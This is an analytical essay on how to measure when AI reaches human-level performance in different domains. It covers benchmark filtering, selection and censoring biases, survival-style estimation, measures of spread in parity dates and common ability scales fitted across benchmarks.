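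Differences between domains can disappear from the dates when designers choose questions that put AI about equally far behind people in each domain. Suppose AI is 20 points behind people in one domain and 60 points behind in another, and gains 20 points a year in both. It will reach human level in one year in the first domain and three years in the second. If designers choose harder questions in the first domain and easier ones in the second, so that the gap is 40 points in both, AI will take two years in each. The dates at which it reaches human level will then differ only if the benchmarks were released at different times.

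Filtering can also make later progress look faster than it is. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 gives the example of a designer who tries a set of questions on a leading model and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the finished test. A new model that is no better but makes mistakes unrelated to the first model's should score 70%, because it would get 70% of any part of the original set right.

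Models tend to make similar mistakes, as shash42 points out, so the real jump would be smaller. Suppose no current model can answer 15 of 100 original questions, and each model gets 70 of the other 85 right. The new test is made from the 30 questions the first model misses. A second, equally good model would get about 12 of them right, or 41%. On a chart, that would look like a large step towards human level, even though AI hadn't improved.

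The two best-documented experiments found different effects of filtering on models. In the HellaSwag study, BERT outscored every other model even though the researchers had filtered the test to make it hard for BERT. AI took 3.4 years to match people on HellaSwag, longer than on SQuAD, GLUE or SuperGLUE, so models don't always recover quickly from filtering.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues applied a related filter to four existing language tests and compared 18 models. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After they filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, only slightly better than chance. Unlike Zellers and colleagues, they found that the filter lowered scores most for models that shared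 an origin with the model used for filtering.

Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. People would probably score lower on those questions too. Comparing AI's score on the filtered questions with a human score from the full test would therefore set the human baseline too high and make AI seem to reach human level later than it did.

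### When tests go where testing is easy

We can date AI's arrival at human level in a domain only if someone has built a test for it and measured people on that test. Suppose there are ten domains, five cheap to test and five expensive. AI reaches human level in the cheap ones in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and in the expensive ones in 2024, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The dates span eight years for the cheap domains and 24 for all ten, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 7.5 years. An analyst with tests for only the cheap domains would report the smaller numbers and could not tell from the data that anything was missing.

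Benchmark designers have good reasons to prefer tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically, and shash42 notes that benchmarks often consist of such tasks. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, excludes tasks with no human score, tasks with fewer than 103 examples, and tasks that a computer couldn't mark as multiple-choice questions or exact matches.

Human baselines are especially expensive for long tasks. According to the LessWrong post, having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Work that takes a person weeks is therefore much less likely to have a parity date than work that takes an hour.

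Expected progress also influences which domains people choose, as when Contextual AI added only language-model benchmarks to its 2023 chart. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses may have encouraged companies to adopt more tests of programming and tool use.

The main table has the same bias. It includes ten benchmarks released from 2016 to 2021, and nine of them use written language or code. The exception, ARC-AGI-1, uses visual puzzles. AI took 6.3 years to reach parity on it, and no more than 3.5 years on any of the others with a parity date. One benchmark isn't enough to conclude that visual domains are generally slower, but the spread can change when an analyst looks beyond text.

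Surveys don't necessarily correct for this. Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. They kept those that were text-only and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing. This suited a study of language benchmarks, but their results can't show how AI's progress on text compares with its progress in vision or robotics.

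AI can succeed early in domains that are hard to test. In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that models improved at summarising and translating text faster than researchers could develop good tests. There might therefore be no reliable date for when AI reached human level in such a domain. Omitting the domain could make the spread of dates look too small if AI reached human level there especially early, but might have little effect if the missing date fell in the middle.

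Some designers now look for domains where AI is weak, which pushes the bias in the other direction. ClockBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense are recent benchmarks of this kind. Epoch AI's essay recommends looking at images, long tasks and work that is hard to grade. In an informal experiment, Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

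If tests before 2024 mostly covered domains where AI was about to succeed, and later tests increasingly covered its weaknesses, the measured spread would grow even if AI's abilities had not become more uneven. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls the informative benchmarks a "moving battery" because researchers studying a long period have to compare results from a changing collection of tests.

### Counting the tests that AI hasn't passed

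The bias from missing slow cases is the easiest of these to correct, because medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a 1958 method that includes patients whose outcome is still unknown. It can also include a benchmark on which AI is still below human level two years after release, by counting its time to parity as more than two years.

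The method estimates S(t), the share of benchmarks on which AI still trails people t years after release:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of benchmarks on which AI reaches parity at time tᵢ, and nᵢ, the number at risk, is the number of benchmarks that are old enough to have been observed for that long and that AI had not passed before tᵢ. The table applies the formula to the 12 invented benchmarks from the 2010, 2020 and 2024 cohorts.

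| Years since release | Benchmarks at risk | Parity reached | Share that remain | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2/4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

AI passes three benchmarks after one year, which leaves nine. Three of those nine belong to the 2024 cohort, which is only two years old, so they leave the calculation before year three. They still count as unpassed in the first row, so the method uses what is known about them. The hardest test in the 2020 cohort still counts as unpassed in year six and then leaves in the same way.

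The estimated shares are correct, because in every cohort AI passes a quarter of the tests after one year, half after three and three-quarters after six. The mean time to parity is the area under the curve, 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4, which is five years and matches the true mean. Averaging the eight recorded times would give 3.9 years.

The result is exact only because the cohorts are identical. The method assumes that tests still under observation have the same prospects as tests of the same age that have left the calculation. Only one benchmark, from 2010, remains in the last row, and it determines the whole estimate after year six. If designers had made the 2024 tests much harder, the method would still predict that AI would pass them on the 2010 timetable.

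An analyst could estimate a separate curve for each cohort, but the curve for 2024 would stop after two years, when AI had passed only a quarter of the tests. The mean would be unknown because it depends on when AI passes the rest.

Abandoned tests are a harder problem. About half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues surveyed had results from fewer than three dates, which *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) treats as evidence that benchmarks lose their relevance as AI improves. But researchers might also stop using a test because nobody is making progress on it. If they tend to abandon such tests, the remaining ones will be unusually easy, and the estimated times to parity will be too short.

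Crossings also aren't independent, although the method's usual margins of error assume they are. One new model can pass several tests at once. In December 2024, versions of OpenAI's o3 passed the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond and the average crowd worker on ARC-AGI-1. Twenty benchmarks may therefore provide much less information than 20 unrelated patients would.

The curve also describes times to parity, so it doesn't directly show the spread of parity dates. To show that spread, an analyst would have to plot calendar years on the horizontal axis and count each benchmark as at risk only from its release date. Estimates for the early years would then depend on very few tests, because only three in the main table came out before 2016. Neither Deveci and Ataman nor Akhtar and colleagues estimated either kind of curve.

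### Comparing benchmarks of the same age

A simpler approach is to compare cohorts over the same length of time after release. In the invented example, AI passes one of the four tests in each cohort within two years, so the share is 25% for 2010, 2020 and 2024. This removes the false speed-up without estimating the missing times.

However, a two-year limit treats a test that takes three years the same as one that takes ten. Small cohorts also make the results unstable. If AI passed one more of the four tests in the 2024 cohort within two years, the share would double to 50%. Giving every cohort the same amount of time also doesn't make them comparable if designers chose harder questions or different domains in later years.

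A statistical model can adjust for age without dividing benchmarks into small groups. Akhtar and colleagues at first found that benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated. After they controlled for age, the correlation fell to 0.22 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations and to become saturated.

### Running old models on new tests

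Running the same model on two tests can show whether one is harder, which cohort comparisons can't. Zellers and colleagues ran ESIM+ELMo, a leading system from before BERT, on both SWAG and HellaSwag, and it scored 59% and 33.3%. Since the system's design was the same, the 26-point difference mostly reflects the difficulty of the tests.

Running old models on a new test can also show how AI progressed in a domain before the test existed. In the example with two domains, models from years 4 and 8 would score 40 and 80 points on the test that appeared in year 12. An analyst would see that AI had been gaining 10 points a year all along, and that the time to parity was short because the test came late. If AI had already passed people before the test appeared, the old models' scores could show roughly when it did.

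Old and new models are easier to compare on a test that covers a wide range of difficulty from the start. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's tasks as an example. The easiest take people a few seconds and the hardest take a programmer many hours, so weak and strong models can both get useful scores. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but it is difficult to say by how much.

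Hard tests give little information about weak models, because weak models all score near the bottom. On HellaSwag, four older systems scored between 31% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An analyst couldn't use such scores to tell which system was closer to human level or how quickly AI had been improving.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a test may include many tasks of similar difficulty, so an early gain of 10 points needn't represent as much progress as a later one. AI could improve steadily for years while its score barely changed, and the score could then rise quickly once AI reached the level of most of the tasks. In that case, extending a straight line backwards from recent scores would misrepresent the earlier progress.

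Some old systems can't be run on new tests. A program from 1998 that only recognises digits can't answer a science question, and companies withdraw older language models from use. Filtered tests can also put the model used as the filter at a particular disadvantage. And researchers may get more out of an old model than anyone could when it was new, by using later techniques such as asking it to write out its reasoning. Its score would then show what the model could have done, but not the frontier score at the time.

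### Starting from the first serious attempt

An analyst can also start counting from researchers' first serious attempt at a problem instead of from a particular benchmark's release. This reduces the bias from benchmarks released late. It also lets an analyst treat a series of benchmarks as one domain, so replacing an old test with a harder one doesn't restart the count. For example, AI matched people on HellaSwag 3.4 years after its release, but 4.2 years after the release of its predecessor, SWAG.

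It is often unclear which attempt should count as the start. AI Impacts says it does not know when researchers developed the first successful image classifiers, so it dates the start to before 1998 and puts the time to reach an untrained person's level at more than 14 years. A strict definition of success would give a later start than the first experiment, and researchers may have done little work for years in between. The uncertainty is probably greater in older fields, which supply the long times to parity.

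Choosing an earlier start date also doesn't change the parity date. Whether researchers date the beginning of image classification to 1998, 2005 or 2009, AI still matched the trained annotator on ImageNet in February 2015. This correction can improve estimates of how long AI takes to reach human level, but it can't change the spread of the parity dates.

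## Have the gaps between domains shortened?

The answer depends on the calculation. The 16 parity dates in the main table have spread further apart as writers have added benchmarks, but times to parity have mostly drawn closer together. No published study appears to track how the spread of parity dates has changed, so the calculations here use the dates in the table.

### The spread in three sets of benchmarks

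The table below covers the six benchmarks on the 2021 chart, the twelve on the 2023 chart and the full set. HumanEval has no parity date, so the 2023 set has 11 dates. The last column adds ARC-AGI-2, SimpleBench and ClockBench, on which AI was below a published human score when last tested. It sets their parity dates to November 2026, the earliest possible if AI still trails on all three, although AI may have passed SimpleBench earlier in the year. The calculations use the same methods for quartiles and standard deviations as the earlier invented example, and count GSM8K's "spring 2022" as April.

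| Spread in years | Six of 2021 | Twelve of 2023 | Full set | Full set plus three uncrossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity dates: range | 7.3 | 11.8 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Parity dates: interquartile range | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Parity dates: standard deviation | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Times to parity: range | 23.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Times to parity: interquartile range | 10.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
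| Times to parity: standard deviation | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

All three measures of spread in the parity dates rise from left to right. For times to parity, Switchboard keeps the range at about 24 years, but the other two measures fall, the interquartile range by a lot.

Most of that fall comes from three old tests. AI took 24 years to match people on Switchboard, 14 on MNIST and nearly six on ImageNet. These tests make up half of the 2021 set but less than a fifth of the full set, so they carry less weight each time someone adds a newer benchmark. Times to parity have not converged among tests released since 2016. AI took between 0.8 and 1.6 years on the three from 2016 to 2018, and between zero and 6.3 years on the seven from 2019 to 2022.

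The range also depends heavily on MNIST, whose parity date is in dispute. If AI matched people on it in about 2016, as Meta AI's figures imply, the range for the six benchmarks falls from 7.3 years to 4.3, because of a difference of three misread digits. Overlap between tests matters less. If the two SQuADs, the two GLUEs, the two mathematics tests and the two ARC-AGI tests each count as one domain, dated by the later test, the standard deviation across the remaining 12 domains is 4.4 years instead of 4.1.

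The choice of human baseline can reverse the trend. Five of the benchmarks also have a lower human score, which AI passed earlier: untrained people on ImageNet (2012), crowd workers on MMLU (September 2020), the weakest participant on MATH (June 2022), PhD-level people from other fields on GPQA Diamond (November 2023) and the average crowd worker on ARC-AGI-1 (December 2024). The next table shows the interquartile range of the parity dates when these five dates are used and the others are unchanged.

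| Interquartile range in years | Six of 2021 | Twelve of 2023 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main baselines | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Lower baselines on five benchmarks | 5.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

With the lower baselines, the middle half of the dates moves closer together as the set grows, but the standard deviation rises from 2.9 years to 4.1. An analyst could therefore honestly report convergence by choosing one measure and one set of baselines, but the other measures and baselines wouldn't show it.

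### Why the range cannot fall

If the first parity date is P₁ and AI still trails people on at least one benchmark at time t, then

final range ≥ t − P₁

Counting from MNIST in February 2012, the range had reached 14.8 years by November 2026 and will reach 15.8 a year later if AI has still not passed ARC-AGI-2 or ClockBench. It will stop growing when AI passes the last test on the list, but it won't shrink. Adding another benchmark can only lengthen it or leave it unchanged. It can shrink only if an early test is removed or its date is changed, so a growing range is no evidence that AI is becoming more uneven.

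If AI took until November 2030 to pass the three benchmarks it hasn't yet passed, the standard deviation of the parity dates would rise from 4.3 years to 5.1, but the interquartile range would stay at 6.8 years, because AI has already passed the benchmarks that determine it. Adding robot housework as a 20th benchmark would raise the interquartile range only to 6.9 years.

For times to parity, the last column of the first table doesn't give lower bounds, because the three benchmarks on which AI hasn't reached human level are too new to show long times. If AI took ten years to reach it on each, the interquartile range would be 7.0 years, three times the figure in the table.

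### The same dates, grouped differently

Each set above contains the one before it. An analyst could instead compare the 2021 benchmarks with those that came later, without mixing them.

| Group | Benchmarks with a parity date | First and last dates | Range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2021 chart | 6 of 6 | Feb 2012 to Jun 2019 | 7.3 |
| Added in 2023 | 5 of 6 | Jan 2021 to Dec 2023 | 2.9 |
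| Added since | 5 of 9 | Sep 2024 to Sep 2026 | 2.0 |

The range now falls from 7.3 years to 2.0, although no date has changed. This calculation is closer to what people usually mean when they say AI is reaching human level in different domains at closer intervals. The average gap between successive crossings also shrank, from 17 months for the first eight crossings to less than seven months for the last eight.

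Both results partly reflect how young the last group's benchmarks are. Four of them have no parity date, and if AI passes one in 2030, the group's range will be over five years. The average gap between crossings also shrinks whenever people build more tests, even if AI improves at the same rate. Dropping every second benchmark from the last eight doubles the average gap, to about 13 months.

### Four pairs of domains

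Comparing two domains at a time avoids summarising a whole list with one number, but the analyst still has to choose a test for each domain. In the next table, a gap is closed if AI has reached human level on both tests.

| Earlier domain | Later domain | Gap in years | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ImageNet, Feb 2015) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1, Jan 2018) | 2.9 | Closed |
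| Question answering (MMLU, Dec 2023) | Computer use (OSWorld, Feb 2026) | 2.2 | Closed |
| Text mathematics (MATH, Sep 2024) | Reading clocks (ClockBench, not by Sep 2026) | Over 2.0 | Open |
| Question answering (MMLU, Dec 2023) | Robot housework (BEHAVIOR-1K) | Unknown | No human score |

AI matched people at labelling photographs three years before it matched them at finding answers in a passage. On newer tests, AI is ahead on text instead. If ClockBench scores keep rising at their recent pace, AI will match people on it about 2.7 years after it matched the gold medallist on MATH. That gap would be about as long as the one a decade earlier.

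The lag behind text mathematics appears shorter for diagrams than for clocks. MMMU tests models on questions with images from many academic subjects. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, models have reached or approached the human score on MMMU since the previous year's report. If they reached it in 2025, they did so four to 15 months after reaching the human score on MATH, a test of text mathematics. On another image-reading test, the lag is more than two years.

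The gap between question answering and computer use depends just as much on the tests. It is 8.1 years if measured from SQuAD 1.1 instead of MMLU, and 1.2 years if measured from GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's own runs of GPQA Diamond, the first model above the human score of 81.2% was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, which got 84%. Using that date would shorten the 1.2-year gap to 11 months. METR used time horizons to estimate a similar gap of about two years. This gap is the best supported of the four because two methods put it at roughly one to two years.

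The gap between question answering and robot housework can't be measured exactly without a human score for the housework. AI passed MMLU's expert score in December 2023, and in November 2026 language models still couldn't load a washing machine in simulation, so the gap is probably nearly three years and still growing.

### Fitting curves to the frontier scores

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, from April 2026, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute comes closest to dating when AI reached a common level on several tests. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Scores exist for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs, because developers stop reporting results on old tests and early models were never run on new ones.

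Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the frontier scores on each of five benchmarks over 2020–2025. The logistic curve is a symmetrical S-shape that levels off at a ceiling, and the Gompertz curve is a lopsided S. He chose between the three with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Frontier scores reached 90%, his threshold for saturation, at different times on different tests. He shows this on a chart without listing the dates, so the last column of the table gives approximate ones from developers' announcements.

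| Benchmark | Points fitted | Best curve | Estimated ceiling | Frontier score reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | None | Mar 2023 |
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | Dec 2023 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | May 2024 |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | None | Sep 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | Late 2025 |

The dates at which frontier scores reached 90% span a little over two and a half years. The human parity dates for the same tests, leaving out HumanEval, span about as long, from spring 2022 to December 2024. The two sets of dates mark different events, though. On MATH the 90% line happens to equal the medallist's score, but on GSM8K the frontier score reached 90% about a year after it passed the children's 60%.

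The data only weakly determine the curves. On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the AIC values for the three curves differ by at most 2.3, and analysts generally treat differences below about two as too small to choose between models. The estimated ceiling of 104% on HumanEval is impossible. The ceiling of 92% on GPQA Diamond was too low, because the best score had reached 93% by the end of 2025. Predictions of when AI will reach human level on a test would need to allow for such errors if they used these curves.

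Krakauer mainly wanted to know whether the same models do well on every test. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Across the 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, that one combination accounted for 90% of the differences. A model that was better at school arithmetic was nearly always better at graduate science too.

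Part of this pattern arises because later models are better at everything. Average yearly gains ranged from nine points on MMLU to 34 on MATH. After Krakauer removed these trends, the share fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together, for which the trends matter little. The share was 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for seven released between April and September 2024. He reads the drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, for example by training some models for long chains of reasoning.

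This is weak evidence against convergence. With only seven models in each group, one unusual model can noticeably change the result. In Krakauer's permutation tests, which compare the data with randomly shuffled scores, no second factor stood out in any period. The analysis also contains no human scores. If every model were twice as far behind people in science as in arithmetic, one factor could still account for all the differences between models, even though AI would be very uneven compared with people.

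### Published estimates of lags

Few researchers have estimated how long one domain lags behind another. METR is one of the few, with an estimate of two years for computer use. Epoch AI's May 2026 essay gives the writer's impression that visual and spatial reasoning lag behind text and are growing quickly from a lower base, but it doesn't estimate the lag.

Other studies measure the difference in level. *CogGym* (2026) compares the answers of models and people in psychology-style experiments using divergence, which is lower when a model's answers are distributed more like people's. Divergence had fallen to 0.10 for text, which is 0.05 above the floor for people, and to 0.15 for images, which is 0.08 above the floor. Among open-weight models, newer ones were no closer to people on text or images than older ones of the same size, though they were slightly closer on video.

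That gap, though, measures how much models differ from people, which needn't match how far apart they are in ability. A model that never made mistakes would differ from people on any test that people sometimes fail.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tests six generations of one model family, Google's Gemini, which avoids the problem of different systems setting different records. Each cognitive subtest orders its items from easy to hard. On semantic knowledge, accuracy was already near the ceiling whichever items the researchers counted, so later generations had little room to improve. The statistical model estimates the change in the odds of a correct answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash onwards, averaged over subtests. This average can rise whether the gap between the best and worst subtests grows, shrinks or stays the same.

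### The case that gaps are shrinking

Eight of the 16 crossings came in the four years from October 2022 to September 2026, and they covered very different abilities, including exam knowledge, competition mathematics, visual puzzles and operating a computer. AI reached human level on OSWorld and ARC-AGI-1 in the same month. If domains were becoming more separate, the recent crossings would probably come mostly from one or two of them.

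The speed of AI's progress within domains is also a reason to expect short gaps between them. Margondai and colleagues find that, where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in about one to two years. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* cites the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that AI accuracy on PhD-level science questions rose from 33% to 70% in 15 months. If this progress takes only a year or two in every domain, two domains that start improving together will reach expert level at close to the same time.

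Recent scores suggest that AI was improving in many domains at once. According to Epoch AI, the best score on each of five tests, covering research mathematics, graduate science, programming, trick questions and visual physics, rose by between 20 and 33 points from October 2024 to September 2025, though points on different tests aren't comparable.

Finally, human advantages that were supposed to last have not lasted long. Leading systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in 2025. On that basis, Margondai and colleagues listed it in July 2026 as a test on which people kept a decisive lead. By that November the best score was 95.8%. They also note that the human lead has been shrinking one benchmark at a time. AI has advanced in some kinds of physical work too. On RLBench, a simulated robot-arm test, the success rate nearly doubled in three years. According to Stanford HAI, the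 driverless-taxi company Waymo was running about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities by the end of 2025.

### The case that gaps persist

People who doubt that the gaps have shortened can compare two pairs of domains. Image recognition and reading comprehension reached human level 2.9 years apart a decade ago, and more recently computer use followed question answering by 2.2 years. These gaps are close enough that the choice of tests could explain the difference. Gaps can also be long even if each climb takes only one to two years, because domains can start climbing at different times. For example, a robot may still be unable to pick up a plate when a model already scores 60% on a science exam.

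AI may also reach human level on a test while remaining below it in the ability the test is meant to measure. Deveci and Ataman found that models often did well on a domain's existing benchmarks, then scored much lower when a harder, unfamiliar one appeared. They suggest that either the new test is more difficult or models had seen parts of the old one in training. If such exposure is common, some parity dates reflect familiarity with a test, and AI is still below human level in that domain.

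The date of parity also depends on the length of the task. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research engineering in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, while people scored twice as high as AI when both had 32 hours. These results come from older models and are probably out of date, but they show that one domain can have several parity dates, and that a benchmark made of short tasks will record only the earliest.

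Learning from video is another example. On Video-MMMU, human experts' scores rose by 33.1 points after they watched an educational video, according to Stanford HAI. GPT-4o had the largest gain of any model tested, 15.6 points, and about a third of the models did worse after watching. OpenAI has since reported a total score for GPT-5 above the human score. But a model can get a high total because it already knew the material, so the total can't show whether it has caught up with humans at learning from video.

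Much of the disagreement is about whether to count physical work. Among tasks done on a screen, the recent record suggests that the gaps have shortened. The tests on which AI is clearly well behind people are mostly tests of perception, such as ClockBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense, which designers chose because AI did badly on them. Counting household work as a domain changes the result. The gap between question answering and robot housework is probably already as long as the gap between photographs and reading was, and it will keep growing until robots catch up with people.

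## What do common ability scales say about when each domain crosses human level?

Every gap between domains calculated so far depends on the single test used for each domain and that test's release date. A common ability scale combines many tests. A statistical fit places AI models, benchmarks and groups of people on the same scale, and AI reaches human level on the date the best model passes the human group.

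According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technique comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. An AI model from 2022 can be compared with people who took a test from 2025, even if nobody ran the model on that test, as long as other tests and models link the two.

### How the scale works

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted such a scale to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a test is

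score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, at 0 and its slope at 1. The fit doesn't use release dates, but the best models' ability rose fairly steadily from 2023, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

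Suppose a test has difficulty 2 and slope 1, and people score 73% on it. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the people's ability is 3. If the best AI model had an ability of 1.9 at the start of 2024 and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, AI reaches 3 at the start of 2026. This date is the same whether the test came out in 2021 or 2027. With raw scores, a test from 2027 would give a parity date of 2027, because AI would already score above people when the test came out.

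### AI against four levels of human skill

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group's published scores as those of another AI model. The "average humans" group is mostly crowd workers, and the "skilled generalists" group is mostly educated people working outside their own field.

| Group | Ability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
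| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, with GPT-5 at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

AI passed the first three groups in about three years. These dates are for different levels of human skill at one kind of work, so they don't measure the gap between domains.

The earliest date is the least certain. Ho and colleagues had few scores from before 2023 and considered them much less reliable. When they included those scores, they estimated an early version of GPT-3 at 1.01, well above the Lab's figure for average humans. The two fits use different benchmarks, so their units match only roughly, but AI may have passed average humans well before late 2022.

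By extending the trend among the three best models at each date, the Lab got a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for AI to reach the top performers' level. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, AI would need about three years from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to close the gap of 1.72 units, and so would reach that level in late 2028. The top performers' position is also based on only two scores, the best player's on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, and the Olympiad medallist's on MATH. The Lab compared the medallist's score on a mixture of easy and hard MATH problems with AI results on the hardest ones.

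Ho and colleagues also found a formula that converts ability, C, into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon in minutes is exp(3.69C − 4.58). For the Lab's human groups, the formula gives about two hours for domain experts, three minutes for skilled generalists and five seconds for average humans. The last figure is absurdly low because the group's position on the ability scale depends on three exam-like tests, including MMLU, on which crowd workers did poorly.

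A reader of the Lab's study objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Lab replied that the levels describe accuracy on closed-ended questions under time limits and do not show that AI can replace anyone at work.

### Why eight benchmarks had to go

The Lab got these results only after dropping eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

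A test's difficulty in the fit depends mainly on how AI models do on it, because nearly all the scores come from models. A puzzle that most models fail therefore counts as hard, even if almost anyone can solve it. Suppose a test of such puzzles has difficulty 2.5 and slope 2, and average people score 98%. Their estimated ability is 4.4. If experts score 81% on a science test with difficulty 2 and the same slope, their estimated ability is only 2.7. The experts could have solved the puzzles too, but their estimate doesn't reflect this because nobody tested them on puzzles.

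To check this explanation, the Lab filled some of the gaps with invented but plausible scores. Most expert groups then moved back above average humans, though average humans still came out too high. Most groups had only two to four real scores.

Dropping the eight tests was reasonable, because a scale that ranks crowd workers above scientists can't produce useful dates. But the dropped tests included ARC-AGI-1, SimpleBench and others on which people had stayed ahead of AI, so the three dates apply only to technical and scientific questions.

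### Four abilities instead of one

Epoch AI keeps an updated version of the scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates models' abilities using only tests from one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering, while keeping each test's difficulty and slope from the general fit. This shows which models are relatively strong in each domain, but dating when AI reached human level would require adding human groups to the scale.

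The Policy Lab's second study, from September 2026, gives every model and human group four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score:

score = g + (1 − g) σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D)

Here g is the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam. A scale with several abilities can rank crowd workers above AI at puzzles and below it at science, so the Lab could put the puzzle tests back.

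The Lab named the four abilities after looking at which tests depended most on each. The table shows where AI stood at the start of September 2026. The Lab ran the fit ten times; six runs gave one placement for the human groups, and four gave another.

| Ability | Typical tests | Six of the ten runs | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | AI is above every human group | Almost the same |
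| Agentic work | Long tasks such as software projects | AI is level with skilled generalists and will pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 | AI is about to pass every human group |
| Fluid reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | AI is past average humans, and will reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | AI is still below average humans |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | People lead, but no recent model has taken the main tests | People still lead |

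In six of the ten runs, AI reaches the level of domain experts in agentic work and fluid reasoning at nearly the same time, because the date for agentic work must fall between September 2026 and mid-2027. In the other four, the two dates are much further apart. Both versions fit the observed scores equally well, so the available data can't show which is right.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of four abilities. The Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities.

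The evidence for several abilities is much stronger than the evidence for where people stand on them. The Lab compared versions of the fit by how well they predicted scores left out of the calculation. The final version beat the single-ability scale by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, but it beat a four-ability version without the extra assumptions by only about 107.

The two sets of runs differ most on agentic work. The Lab had no human scores for the three tests that define this ability most clearly, so the human groups' positions come from less direct evidence, such as the students' score on OSWorld. In the four runs that gave a different result, these positions are 2.7 units lower on average. On scientific knowledge, for which the Lab had many human scores, the average difference is 0.04.

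The science result also conflicts with the raw scores. In the Lab's fit, every model since 2023 is above the human groups in science, although no AI reached the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond until December 2024. One likely reason is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. PhD-level specialists scored only 43% on its chemistry questions, and the best model scored 81%. The Lab says the result reflects how much these tests reward broad recall. In its first study, the Lab estimated that AI passed domain experts in 2025. If that date is closer to the truth, AI will reach expert level in fluid reasoning about two years later than in science, or about four years later if the 2023 date is right.

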